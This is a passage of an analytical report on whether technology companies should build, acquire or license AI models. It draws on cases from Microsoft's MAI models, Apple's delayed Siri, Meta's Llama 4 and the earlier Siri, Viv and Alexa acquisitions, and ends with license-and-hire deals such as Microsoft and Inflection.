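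Apple's on-device model of 2025 was similarly limited in purpose. Apple intended it for summarizing text, picking out names and dates, and short dialogue, and said it was not a chatbot for general knowledge. To train it by distillation, Apple expanded an existing 3-billion-weight model into a larger teacher instead of training one from scratch, which cut the cost of training the teacher by 90%.

A feature model that only writes spreadsheet formulas doesn't need to be good at poetry, whereas a frontier model has to handle requests that nobody anticipated. The feature model's developer can also collect examples of its task, train on them and measure the result directly. A company can test whether the small model is good enough by giving users both it and the large one and checking which answers they keep.

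Microsoft did roughly this with Excel. It started from MAI Code 1 Flash, a small coding model that uses 5 billion weights at a time, and trained it further on spreadsheet work. In user feedback, the resulting model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*. Microsoft published no comparison for less common tasks, where a larger model would be expected to do better.

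### Whether ownership is worth the price

One argument for building a model is that it gives a company more control. A company that holds the weights decides when to retire a version, and if it also trained the model, it knows what went into it. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* argues that nobody can fully understand a model's behavior, or credibly improve it, without being able to account for what shaped it. Microsoft says it therefore trained the model on traceable data and did not distill from other companies' models.

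A platform owner doesn't have to build a model to hold its weights, though, because an open-weight model offers the same control. Training a model in-house adds knowledge of the data and a say over the next version, but even the knowledge of the data has gaps. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Microsoft drew on 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a web archive whose terms grant no rights to the pages it stores.

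A platform owner that runs its own model doesn't pay a supplier's profit margin on each request. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's margin before research and staff costs was about 40% in 2025. A customer with the same running costs as Anthropic could have saved at most about 40 cents on each dollar it paid, and would have had to cover the cost of training its own model from those savings.

Microsoft claims far larger savings than 40%. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) that the division's model for Excel matched GPT-5.4 while being "up to 10× more efficient". Most of such a saving must come from using a smaller model, because removing a supplier's margin can't cut costs tenfold unless the margin is 90%. But outside suppliers sell small models too, and a platform owner can tune an open-weight one. The fair comparison would be with another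 company's small tuned model, and Microsoft hasn't published that comparison for Excel.

Building may also let a company learn from how people use its product. Microsoft trained MAI Code 1 Flash inside the software that runs GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, so that the model learned with the same tools it would use in the product. A supplier that sells one model to thousands of customers has less reason to tailor its training to any one of them.

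This requires the right to change the weights, but the company could get that right by license or from an open-weight model. It also needs data it's allowed to use. Apple says it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data or their interactions. Microsoft promises business customers that whatever a model learns from their workflows stays theirs. That promise probably helps sales, but it means Microsoft can't use what a model learns from one customer's work in a model for everyone.

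The last argument for building in-house is bargaining power. If Microsoft can handle a request itself, OpenAI can't charge much more for it than Microsoft would spend doing so. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic out for its own AI* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, feared that relying too heavily on one partner would make his company "the next IBM". The threat to switch works only for tasks that the in-house model can do, so it gives little protection on the hardest ones. And since models age quickly, the platform owner has to keep paying for retraining to keep the threat credible.

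Only the last of the four arguments requires a frontier model, and only for the hardest requests. The other three (control, lower running costs and learning from use) are reasons to train small models for particular features, at least where a company has enough traffic to justify the work.

### Microsoft: feature by feature

Microsoft's original contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing general AI independently until the two companies renegotiated in September 2025. The contract still allowed smaller projects, such as Phi, a family of models that Microsoft distilled from OpenAI's.

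In March 2025, *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI's* (Day, 2025) reported, based on one unnamed person, that a new family of models called MAI had produced test results competitive with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That August, Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, a general language model trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between answers from unnamed models. Renting that many chips for a month would cost $16 million to $32 million at the prices Denain and Wu assume, so the training run was probably cheap by frontier standards.

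The renegotiated contract let Microsoft build competing models while keeping its license to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Suleyman formed a "superintelligence" team in November 2025. Its first public releases, in April 2026, were models for transcription, speech and images, and he said frontier-class language models would take another year or two.

Seven models followed in June, led by MAI-Thinking-1. In Microsoft's tests, it scored 97.0% on a set of competition math problems, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 95.6% and behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.8%. It trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on graduate-level science and longer coding tasks. Microsoft reported that people preferred the model's answers to Sonnet 4.6's in blind comparisons.

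By July, Microsoft had begun replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in some product features, where its own models were cheaper or customers needed their data kept in a particular place. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, also reported that the two partners' models still handled most of the traffic in Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants.

Microsoft has named two of the products involved, GitHub Copilot and Excel, and says it is extending the method to Outlook and PowerPoint. It reports that developers using GitHub Copilot accepted code from MAI Code 1 Flash about 10% more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. They also came back on later days more often, by 11% compared with developers using the Claude model and by 6% compared with those using OpenAI's. All three are small models. These are Microsoft's own figures, but they measure what developers did with real code,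 which is harder to tune for than a benchmark. The Excel model can also run on Nvidia's older A100 chips, which makes it cheaper to deploy.

In November, Microsoft AI claimed in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) that MAI Code 2 reached 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. 吴 (2026), in *微软编程 AI 模型*, gives Microsoft's figures for the average costs per task behind these ratios: $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5.

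The last 4% of quality can still be worth paying for. If quality means the share of tasks a model completes, and Opus 5.5 completes 70 out of 100, MAI Code 2 would complete about 67. Using Opus for all 100 tasks would cost about $600 more, or roughly $210 for each extra task completed. That price is reasonable if a failed task takes a developer an afternoon to fix, but not if it takes ten minutes. Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, takes Microsoft to be betting that failures in most coding work are quick to fix. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) does describe the models as built for everyday business coding.

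One of the November cost ratios may depend on a promotional discount. Microsoft says the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash costs 65% as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. 吴 gives that ratio alongside an average cost of $0.052 a task, which reflects a 50% discount. If the ratio does depend on the discount, MAI Code 2 Flash would cost about 30% more than GPT-6 Luna at full price. It would still cost about 40% as much as Claude Haiku 5.5, instead of the advertised 20%. Microsoft reports a higher average pass rate for its model on three coding tests, 61.0% against 55.1% for Luna and 53.9% for Haiku.

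These are all prices to customers, and Microsoft sets its own prices. They don't show how much Microsoft saves in its own products, which depends on its running costs and the terms of its OpenAI license.

### Apple: a good small model and a late assistant

Apple introduced its own models in June 2024, a small one for its devices and a larger one for its servers. It also announced a new Siri that would draw on a user's messages and calendar, understand what was on the screen and act inside apps. In March 2025 it postponed those features, saying they would arrive "in the coming year".

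The 2025 versions of the models were respectable for their size. In Apple's own human evaluations, the small model did better than Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen-2.5-3B. The server model beat Meta's similarly sized Llama 4 Scout at answering text questions but trailed OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out a year earlier.

Accounts of the Siri delay differ on the cause. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said in June 2025 that Apple had a working first version but that its design couldn't reach the quality customers expected, so the company had moved to a second design. Bloomberg reported that an Apple manager had told staff the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. The Information reported that Apple had changed its plans over whether Siri should use small models on the phone or one large model in the cloud, and that there was friction between the AI and software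 teams. The New York Times reported that finance executives had cut back a request for more AI chips in 2023.

These explanations are compatible, and Federighi's fits the reported failure rate quite well. An assistant that acts inside apps has to get every step right. If it handles each of five steps correctly 95% of the time, it finishes the task only 77% of the time. Summarizing an email takes one step, and a clumsy sentence in the summary is easier to forgive than the wrong message sent to someone's boss.

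Apple then moved Siri from its AI chief, John Giannandrea, to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset. Ruoming Pang, who ran the team building Apple's foundation models, left for Meta in July 2025. In December Apple announced that Giannandrea would retire. By then the company was considering outside models for Siri, and its agreement with Google followed in January.

### Meta: starting over at the frontier

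Meta had the most experience of the three. It had released several generations of Llama, and developers everywhere had built on the weights. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many of them. Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation to LMArena, where it ranked near the top, but released a different version to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

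Mark Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the program. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple. Bloomberg reported that Pang's pay package was worth more than $200 million over several years, about what Z.ai spent on research computing in a year. Meta's capital spending, most of it on servers and data centers, was about $72 billion for 2025.

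While the new group worked, Meta considered using its rivals' models. The Information reported in August 2025 that the group's leaders had discussed putting Google's Gemini or OpenAI's models into its AI products until Meta's own models improved. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Meta had postponed its next model and that its AI leaders had again discussed licensing Gemini temporarily. Neither report described a signed agreement.

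Muse Spark came out that April, about a year after Llama 4. Unlike Llama 4, it was released without public weights. Meta acknowledged that it still lagged in coding and long autonomous tasks. The model was a real recovery, and it probably cost more than any other attempt to catch up so far.

### Money, staff, organization or the standard

Money alone doesn't explain the results. Meta spent the most and still postponed models, while ten people at Microsoft produced a competitive transcription system. A shortage of chips may have slowed Apple, but it could easily have afforded more and chose other priorities.

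Staff losses are a poor explanation for Siri's delay, because Pang left four months after Apple announced the delay. They may have influenced Apple's later decision to use Google's models. Meta's hiring seems to have helped, but Meta also changed its leadership, data supply and training methods in the same year, so outsiders can't separate the effects.

Organization looks more important. Microsoft trained its coding model inside the product that would use it, with that product's tests, whereas Apple's AI and software groups reportedly disagreed over what to build. But both accounts may be biased, because failed projects tend to attract stories about infighting and most of the account of Microsoft's success comes from Microsoft.

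The standard each company aimed for is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Apple provides the most useful comparison because, in the same years and under the same management, it built a small model that did its limited job and an assistant that wasn't reliable enough to release. Microsoft's record is similar. Its general model ranked 13th in 2025, and its Excel model matched a leading one on common tasks in 2026, although the Excel model also came after another year of progress.

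Microsoft had another advantage. Because it had a license from OpenAI and access to Anthropic's models, it could switch a feature to its own model only when that model was ready and leave the other features as they were. Apple had announced what Siri would do before it had a model that could do it, and the ChatGPT option it had added to Siri answered general questions but couldn't act across a user's apps. If Suleyman's estimate holds, Microsoft's attempt at a frontier language model will produce results in 2027 or 2028, and Microsoft will have far less choice about which tasks that model takes on.

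## How voice assistants were acquired: Siri, Viv and Alexa

Apple, Samsung and Amazon faced an earlier version of the choice to build, acquire or license in the 2010s, when they wanted to let people talk to their products. Each bought at least one startup to help, while Microsoft and Google mostly built their own assistants. All these assistants worked very differently from a large language model, which affects what the buyers got for their money.

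### How the assistants worked

Siri began at SRI International, a research institute in California. According to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*, the phone sent a recording of the user's speech to remote servers, where speech recognition software turned it into text. Another program then interpreted the text. After carrying out the request, Siri answered aloud through text-to-speech software.

The middle step limited everything else. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, who helped build Alexa at Amazon, explain how it worked there in *Just ASK* (2017). The software matched each sentence to one of a list of "intents", or things a user might want done, and put the details into "slots". A request for tomorrow's horoscope would match an intent named GetHoroscope, with "tomorrow" in the slot for the date. Ordinary code then used the intent and slot to fetch the answer.

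For each action Alexa could perform, a developer had to write an intent, some sample sentences and the code to carry it out. Machine learning helped Alexa recognize wordings the developer hadn't thought of, but neither machine learning nor better speech recognition could add an action that nobody had written.

The list also grew slowly. Amazon's own engineers asked for voice features much faster than Alexa's language experts could add them. Amazon responded with a kit that let developers add features themselves, and by November 2017 they had released more than 25,000 "skills". But users generally had to open a skill by name or mention it in the request, and they couldn't use the rest of Alexa until the skill had finished. Google and Microsoft released similar kits.

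A company that bought an assistant therefore got the actions the assistant's developers had already written, some tools for writing more, and perhaps the developers themselves. It also had to keep adding actions. A foundation model still needs connections to other software before it can book a table, but it can interpret a request that nobody planned for.

The old design had one advantage for a buyer: speech recognition, interpretation and speech synthesis were separate programs that mostly passed text to one another, so a company could buy or license one and replace it later. Kumar and colleagues kept the link between Alexa's language software and developers' code simple so that Amazon could change its models without breaking the skills.

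### What each company bought

Siri came out of CALO, a project that SRI led for DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency. According to SRI's *Siri*, the institute spun off a company in 2007, which raised $24 million. Its iPhone app came out on February 4, 2010, and Steve Jobs contacted the company three weeks later, according to MacRumors' *A Look at the History of Siri* (2013). News that Apple had bought the company emerged on April 28, but Apple never disclosed the price. Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) gave a reported range of $150 million to $250 million, and Weber's *Secrets of Siri*, a history for the Computer History Museum, uses an estimate of $200 million. Xconomy also reported that taxpayers had already spent at least $150 million on the research behind Siri.

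Siri had nearly become an Android exclusive for the carrier Verizon, so Apple's purchase also kept it from competitors. Norman Winarsky, a Siri co-founder, had leaned toward staying independent, but he saw a risk in running an assistant without deep integration into a phone's operating system, according to Big Technology's *Siri Co-Founder*. Apple could offer that integration, and a startup couldn't get it any other way. This is Teece's argument about complementary assets from the seller's side.

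Apple used only part of what it bought. The original app drew on 42 web services, and Apple dropped many of them when it built Siri into iOS. The founders had also planned to earn a commission on purchases that Siri completed, such as hotel bookings. The version Apple unveiled with the iPhone 4S in October 2011 could set reminders, schedule appointments, and look up restaurants and weather. The Information credits Siri with rescuing the launch of an otherwise modest phone, which sold four million units in three days.

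Samsung first licensed speech technology from Nuance for its S Voice assistant, according to iClarified's *Nuance CEO Confirms That Apple Uses Its Technology for Siri* (2013). In October 2016, Samsung agreed to buy Viv Labs, whose founders, Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Chris Brigham, had all worked on Siri. A regulatory filing put the price at 238.9 billion won, which Axios converted to $209 million and VentureBeat to about $215 million. Most of it was goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. Viv had about 30 employees, so the price was roughly $7 million per employee.

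Viv tried to avoid relying on the hand-written list. MacRumors' *Samsung Acquires Viv, the AI Assistant From the Creators of Siri* (2016) describes a method called dynamic program generation, in which the software worked out what the user wanted and wrote its own steps for answering. In a demonstration, Kittlaus asked whether it had rained in Seattle a couple of days earlier, then asked a follow-up question about the temperature, which Viv understood from the context. The idea looks prescient now, but a prepared demonstration doesn't show how often the method worked.

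Amazon decided what to build before it bought any companies. The opening chapter of Brad Stone's *Amazon Unbound*, previewed on Perlego, quotes a January 2011 email in which Jeff Bezos proposed a $20 device "with its brains in the cloud" that people would control by voice. He sketched the speaker on a whiteboard a few weeks later, and his team then looked for startups that could supply the parts. Nuance had already bought most of the leading American speech companies. The team tested those that remained by asking them to make the Kindle catalog searchable by voice, which let it study their methods while keeping the real product secret.

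Yap turned speech into text. Ivona, a Polish company, turned text into speech, and Amazon already used its software in Kindle Fire tablets, according to Publishers Weekly. Evi, from a British startup called True Knowledge, answered factual questions.

| Startup | Buyer and date | Price | Main product that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | Apple, April 2010 | $150–250 million (reported) | iPhone 4S, October 2011 |
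| Yap | Amazon, September 2011 | About $25 million (reported) | Echo speaker, November 2014 |
| Ivona | Amazon, announced January 2013 | Not disclosed | Echo speaker, November 2014 |
| Evi | Amazon, reported in 2013 | $26 million (reported) | Echo speaker, November 2014 |
| Viv | Samsung, October 2016 | 238.9 billion won (filing) | Bixby 2.0, August 2018 |

The date of the Yap acquisition comes from Boulton's (2011) *Amazon Buys Yap, Joining Apple, Google in Speech Recognition*. Boulton found that the buyer was a shell company that shared an address with an Amazon building. The price of Evi comes from a TechCrunch report, based on unnamed sources, that Stratechery quotes in *Amazon Reportedly Acquires Siri-Like Evi App*.

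### Whether buying saved time

Apple's purchase of Siri best supports the claim that buying saves time. Apple put Siri on the iPhone about 18 months after the purchase, using research that had taken SRI and its partners years. Microsoft built Cortana largely in-house and didn't introduce it until April 2014.

But Apple may have used up some of that lead repairing Siri. The Information spoke to a dozen former employees for a 2018 investigation, which *How Siri Got Off Track* (2018) summarizes. Many thought Apple had rushed Siri out and then argued for years about whether to patch it or start again. Richard Williamson, who took charge of Siri soon after it came out, said it had been "a disaster" at launch. Kittlaus replied that it had worked well and only needed scaling because so many people used it, according to Daring Fireball's *The Information on What Went Wrong With Siri* (2018). Both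 men were defending their own work, so neither account is neutral.

Apple began developing SiriKit, which lets outside apps work with Siri, in 2012 and released it in 2016. Former executives said that opening Siri up was risky because the software was so "brittle and inflexible". Siri's founders had wanted outside developers to extend it from the start, much as they extend the iPhone through the App Store. Amazon let developers extend Alexa in this way while Apple was still preparing SiriKit.

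Viv didn't speed up Samsung's Bixby assistant. A Samsung executive said in November 2016 that the next Galaxy phone would include Viv's work. But by February the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Bixby would be an upgraded S Voice instead, according to Android Authority's *Galaxy S8's Bixby assistant to be based on S Voice* (2017). Even so, Bixby's voice feature missed the phone's launch. Fortune (2017) relayed a report that Bixby had done worse in English than in Korean in internal tests, and wrote that Americans got the voice feature on July 19, 2017.

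Samsung released Viv's technology in Bixby 2.0 in August 2018, 22 months after buying Viv. A reviewer found it much better than the first Bixby and ahead of Alexa and Google Assistant at remembering context, according to *Bixby Could Land in 500 Million Samsung Devices Annually* (2018). Samsung still had no marketplace for additions by outside developers, while Amazon had passed 25,000 such additions, called skills, nine months earlier. It is not known how good Bixby 2.0 would have been if Samsung had written it alone.

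Amazon's purchases saved less time than Bezos hoped. He wanted a device within six to twelve months, but the Echo took more than three years after the Yap deal. Yap had built software that transcribed voicemail, which people record with a phone at their mouths. The Echo had to understand someone across a room, despite echoes and other people talking. Yap's head of research, Jeff Adams, told Amazon that the goal was unrealistic, and Amazon told him to hire more people and take as long as he needed.

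Amazon discarded much of Yap's technology and had to collect its own recordings. From 2013 it worked with Appen, a data company, to fill rooms with Echo devices and pay temporary workers to talk to them (AI Magazine, 2022). Bezos authorized hundreds of millions of dollars for the project before the first Echo went on sale, while Yap and Evi together cost about $51 million. The purchases mainly saved Amazon from having to build a speech team from scratch, in a field where Nuance already employed many of the experienced people.

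### Whether the people stayed

Kittlaus left Apple in 2011, the year Siri launched, and Cheyer left in 2012, according to MacRumors' *Last Siri Co-Founder, Tom Gruber, Retires From Apple* (2018). Gruber, the other co-founder to join, stayed until 2018. Apple kept the founders' code but lost the two who went on to start Viv, which a direct competitor then bought. This is a clear example of Klein and colleagues' point about employees' knowledge.

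More of the original team left later. Efrati reported that Darren Haas, one of its last remaining members, had left for General Electric in 2016, a few weeks after a colleague. Efrati also described infighting over Apple's decision to run iCloud and iTunes on a software platform the Siri team had built. So Apple got lasting value from these engineers' work, but in a part of the business that had little to do with voice.

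Samsung tried to keep Viv's founders by giving them autonomy. Samsung (2016) said that the team would "continue to operate independently under its existing leadership", and Viv was still a separate division two years later. Cheyer left in 2020, and at least seven other people left the Bixby team between January and April that year, according to VentureBeat (2020). *Samsung Bixby Developer Relations Team Cuts Staff* (2020) reported that in September Samsung closed what remained of the group that recruited developers for Bixby. Samsung merged Viv into its American research arm in March 2021, saying that Bixby now needed closer integration with Galaxy devices, according to Jung's *Samsung Electronics Merged with VIV Labs*.

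Independence may have kept the founders longer, but it probably also slowed the work of fitting their technology into the phone. Grossman and Hart's theory predicts this kind of trade-off. The Samsung case doesn't show how much independence mattered, since other problems with Bixby could explain both the slow progress and the departures.

Amazon dismissed Yap's founders and kept the speech scientists, who became the core of a new office near MIT. It wanted specialists to solve a problem it had already defined, whereas Apple and Samsung had bought companies whose founders had their own plans. That could explain why the purchase worked out better for Amazon. Another possible reason is that salaried engineers often can't afford to leave as easily as founders who have just sold a company.

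### Whether ownership secured the product

For its first few years, Siri relied on an outside supplier, Nuance, for speech recognition. Nuance's chief executive, Paul Ricci, confirmed in May 2013 that his company provided Apple's voice recognition but not the AI that interpreted requests, according to AppleInsider's *Nuance confirms its voice technology is behind Apple's Siri*. Nuance had worked with Siri since before Apple bought it and also supplied Samsung and HTC, so a competitor could buy much the same recognition.

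Apple hired experts in neural networks, which also underlie today's language models, and switched Siri's American users to a new recognition system on July 30, 2014. The rest of the world followed on August 15, according to 9to5Mac. Apple kept some of the earlier techniques, so it may not have dropped Nuance's technology all at once. Business Insider's *Apple completely changed how Siri works and almost nobody noticed* called the switch the biggest change to Siri since launch. Because a speech recognizer turns sound into text, Apple could replace it without redesigning Siri. In terms of the hold-up argument, Apple's investment in Siri wasn't very specific to Nuance.

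Apple found it much harder to replace the parts of Siri that interpreted requests, even though it owned them. *Why Apple just bought an artificial intelligence startup* (Vanian, 2015) reported that Apple had bought VocalIQ, a startup in Cambridge, England, whose software helped computers understand human language. The software kept learning from conversations, and VocalIQ's team regarded Siri as a "manually-crafted system" that their technology could improve. By 2018 Apple had fitted it into one feature, the calendar, according to a passage in Pixel Envy's *The Information Looks at the History of Siri*. When engineers have written each action separately, they have to replace the old method one action at a time.

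Samsung owned Bixby but depended on Google for Android and for a share of its search revenue. A Google finance director set out what Google wanted in return in an email of September 2017, Cramer's *BC Deal Review* (2023), which became public as an exhibit in the U.S. search case. Samsung had agreed to most of the terms verbally by July, though not yet signed them:

- Bixby couldn't appear in Samsung's own browser or keyboard.
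- Google would be the only search engine that Bixby turned to for general questions it couldn't answer itself. Others could handle specialized requests such as travel.
- Samsung couldn't ship phones that responded to another company's wake word.
- Setting up a phone would include two screens for Google Assistant.

A separate agreement, already signed, made a long press on the home button open Google. Samsung kept a dedicated button for Bixby, which Cramer listed among the risks to Google because it might divert searches. Google evidently thought Bixby was worth containing, and its revenue payments limited where Samsung could put the assistant but didn't stop Samsung from having one.

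Few people used Bixby. In a 2019 survey that VentureBeat cites, 4% of American adults said they used it on a phone, against 44% for Siri and 30% for Google Assistant. In July 2020, Dave and Jin (2020) reported for Reuters, from correspondence they had seen, that Samsung might remove Bixby from its phones under a new deal for a share of Google's revenue. Samsung denied having such plans. If the report was right, Bixby still had some value as a concession, though that was a poor return on $209 million.

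Siri reached its 44% despite its reputation. In 2018 it was available on more than 500 million devices and had 375 million monthly users, because Apple installed it on its products. Siri's quality mattered more on the HomePod speaker, since people operate a speaker mainly by voice and could choose Amazon's or Google's instead. Reviewers praised the sound but disliked Siri, and The Information's reporters thought Siri was arguably the main reason for weak early sales.

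Building an assistant in-house didn't guarantee its success either. Microsoft built Cortana and put it on Windows, but few people carried a Windows phone. It withdrew Cortana's apps for other phones in 2021 and retired the Windows app in 2023, steering users to a new assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. Google's own assistant did far better, but Google also had Android, its search engine and voice search that already worked on phones in 2010. Because Google had all of these advantages, it is hard to tell from its success whether building works better than buying.

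Five companies are too few to separate the effect of a purchase from the size of the buyer's market, its management or its luck. The cases are also well known, and many small purchases must have failed without anyone writing about them. There is also no way to observe how Apple would have done if it had licensed an assistant instead of buying Siri. Viv came closest to testing whether a buyer would have done better with a more flexible design, but Samsung put it on phones where a long press already opened Google Assistant.

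## Buying a model developer: mergers, hiring deals and minority stakes

Apple paid roughly $200 million for Siri. In November 2026, investors valued the model developer Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 7,500 times as much (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). Hardly any platform owner could now buy a leading developer outright, so most have instead bought a team, a license or a block of shares. The value of each depends on which parts of a developer still work under a new owner or employer.

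### What survives a change of owner

A buyer gets the finished weights on the first day, but it would lose any lead within months if it lost the researchers. When the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined Microsoft's deal with the startup Inflection, it similarly argued that a developer's existing intellectual property is unlikely to stay competitive unless a skilled team keeps working on it (*Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, 2024).

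The team is therefore the main asset, and the buyer can't own it. Retention bonuses keep people for a few years. After that they can leave for a competitor, because California, where many of these companies are based, doesn't enforce non-compete agreements.

Computing contracts last longer, but they can be a burden. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, between May 2026 and April 2036. A buyer short of chips might want that capacity, but Google would be paying a rival cloud company for a decade unless the contract let it leave.

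Customers are the part of the purchase that a buyer is most likely to lose. Marketplaces run by cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as competitors as well as partners. If one of the three bought Anthropic, it would need the other two to keep selling Claude. After Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave.

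A developer's brand may be worth nothing to a platform owner that already has its own. Microsoft told the CMA that it didn't want Inflection's chatbot, users or trademark, because it had already invested in Copilot.

### The argument for buying

The case for buying a developer has four premises:

- The platform owner's product needs a model that the company can't train soon enough.
- No contract can secure such a model on acceptable terms for as long as the product needs it.
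- The developer will still make good models after the purchase.
- The developer is for sale at less than the purchase would add to the buyer's profits.

Meta's trouble with Llama 4 shows that even a rich company can be in the position the first premise describes. The second premise is weaker when there are several good enough suppliers. Even when there is only one, buying it leaves the buyer vulnerable to its new employees, as General Motors was to the Fisher brothers. The third premise depends on those employees staying.

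The price is the hardest part to justify when buying a model developer. The table gives the most recent valuations for the two leading developers and some older ones for smaller developers.

| Developer | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion | Share offering, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Target for private investment, reported December 2026 |
| xAI | $250 billion | Merger with SpaceX, February 2026 |
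| Mistral | €11.7 billion | Funding round, September 2025 |
| MiniMax | About $6.5 billion | Offer price in Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| Z.ai | About $6.5 billion | Offer price in Hong Kong, January 2026 |

Some of these figures are a poor guide to what a buyer would pay. Elon Musk controlled both sides of the xAI deal, and MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in a week around the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If $83 a share corresponds to $1.5 trillion, that rise added about $500 billion to the cost of buying the company, before any premium for control.

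The buyer would also take on the developer's future spending. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gives some idea of the scale.

Suppose a platform owner could buy Anthropic for $1.5 trillion and would otherwise earn 5% on that money, or $75 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue from all its customers in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so the owner's savings on its own fees couldn't come close to justifying the purchase. The owner would have to believe that Anthropic would earn more under its ownership than investors already expect it to earn alone, even after some customers left. The platform's distribution might add that much, but the owner can also sell that distribution to Anthropic without buying the company.

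The leading developers aren't really for sale either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company that the founders organized, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Someone who bought every publicly traded share would still be outvoted on those matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects most of the directors. OpenAI's board rejected a $97.4 billion bid from a group led by Musk in February 2025, when the company was worth a fraction of what it now hopes to be worth.

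A large platform owner could afford to buy Mistral or MiniMax. But the acquired model would be weaker than one it could license from a leading developer, and a comparable model may be free to download. Buying a second-tier developer makes most sense as a way to hire its staff, though Microsoft and Google have hired developers' staff without buying the companies.

### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

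Microsoft's agreement with Inflection in March 2024 is the best-documented license-and-hire deal, because the CMA published its structure with the prices removed.

Microsoft first made job offers to individual Inflection employees, with no minimum number who had to accept. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection, and Karén Simonyan, its chief scientist, joined Microsoft along with almost all their colleagues. Microsoft paid for a license to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement. The license was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using the technology and sell it to others.

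Under a separate agreement, Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It also increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. It lent some of the engineers back for a transition period so Inflection could keep its systems running.

A company that hires a startup's employees may also pay the startup, even though the employees are free to resign. They know the startup's trade secrets, and investors who have just lost the company's founders have good reason to sue. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the license so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking litigation. The payment also returns some of the investors' money, which makes them less likely to object.

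MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the price of the deal at $650 million. Bloomberg reported that about $620 million paid for the license and $30 million for the waiver of claims.

Google has made two deals of this kind, with Character.AI and Windsurf. Character.AI ran a popular app for talking to fictional characters. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, before he left Google in 2021. Windsurf made a coding tool. OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion, but that deal collapsed.

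| | Microsoft and Inflection | Google and Character.AI | Google and Windsurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2024 | August 2024 | July 2025 |
| Reported price | $650 million | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Who moved | Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all the staff | Shazeer, co-founder Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of 130 staff | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff |
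| What the buyer licensed, non-exclusively | All the intellectual property relevant to its models and chatbot | Its language model technology | Some of its coding technology |
| What remained | The chatbot Pi and a new business selling models to companies | The app and its users | The product, its customers and most of the staff |

If the license is valued at zero, Google paid about $90 million for each person who came from Character.AI. Samsung paid about $7 million per employee for Viv. The comparison overstates the price of talent, because some of Google's money paid for the license and most of the rest went to shareholders, but it shows how much a few researchers can add to a price.

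How soon the buyer benefits seems to depend on what the team has to build. Google released Antigravity, a coding tool built by Mohan's team, four months after the Windsurf deal. Microsoft didn't release its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, until June 2026, more than two years after hiring Suleyman, although its contract with OpenAI limited what it could build for much of that time. By then the model technology it had licensed from Inflection was of little use. Shazeer returned to Google to help lead Gemini, which later became one of the strongest models, but nobody can separate his contribution from that of the large research organization Google already had.

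The startups fared differently. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, turned to business customers and in August 2024 capped free use of Pi to save computing power. Character.AI kept its users and said it would rely more on other companies' models. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought what was left of Windsurf three days after Google's deal. Until then, many Windsurf employees had faced owning shares in a company that had lost its founders. If startup employees come to expect this, they may ask for more salary and fewer shares, which would make promising startups more expensive to run.

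### A full purchase and two that didn't happen

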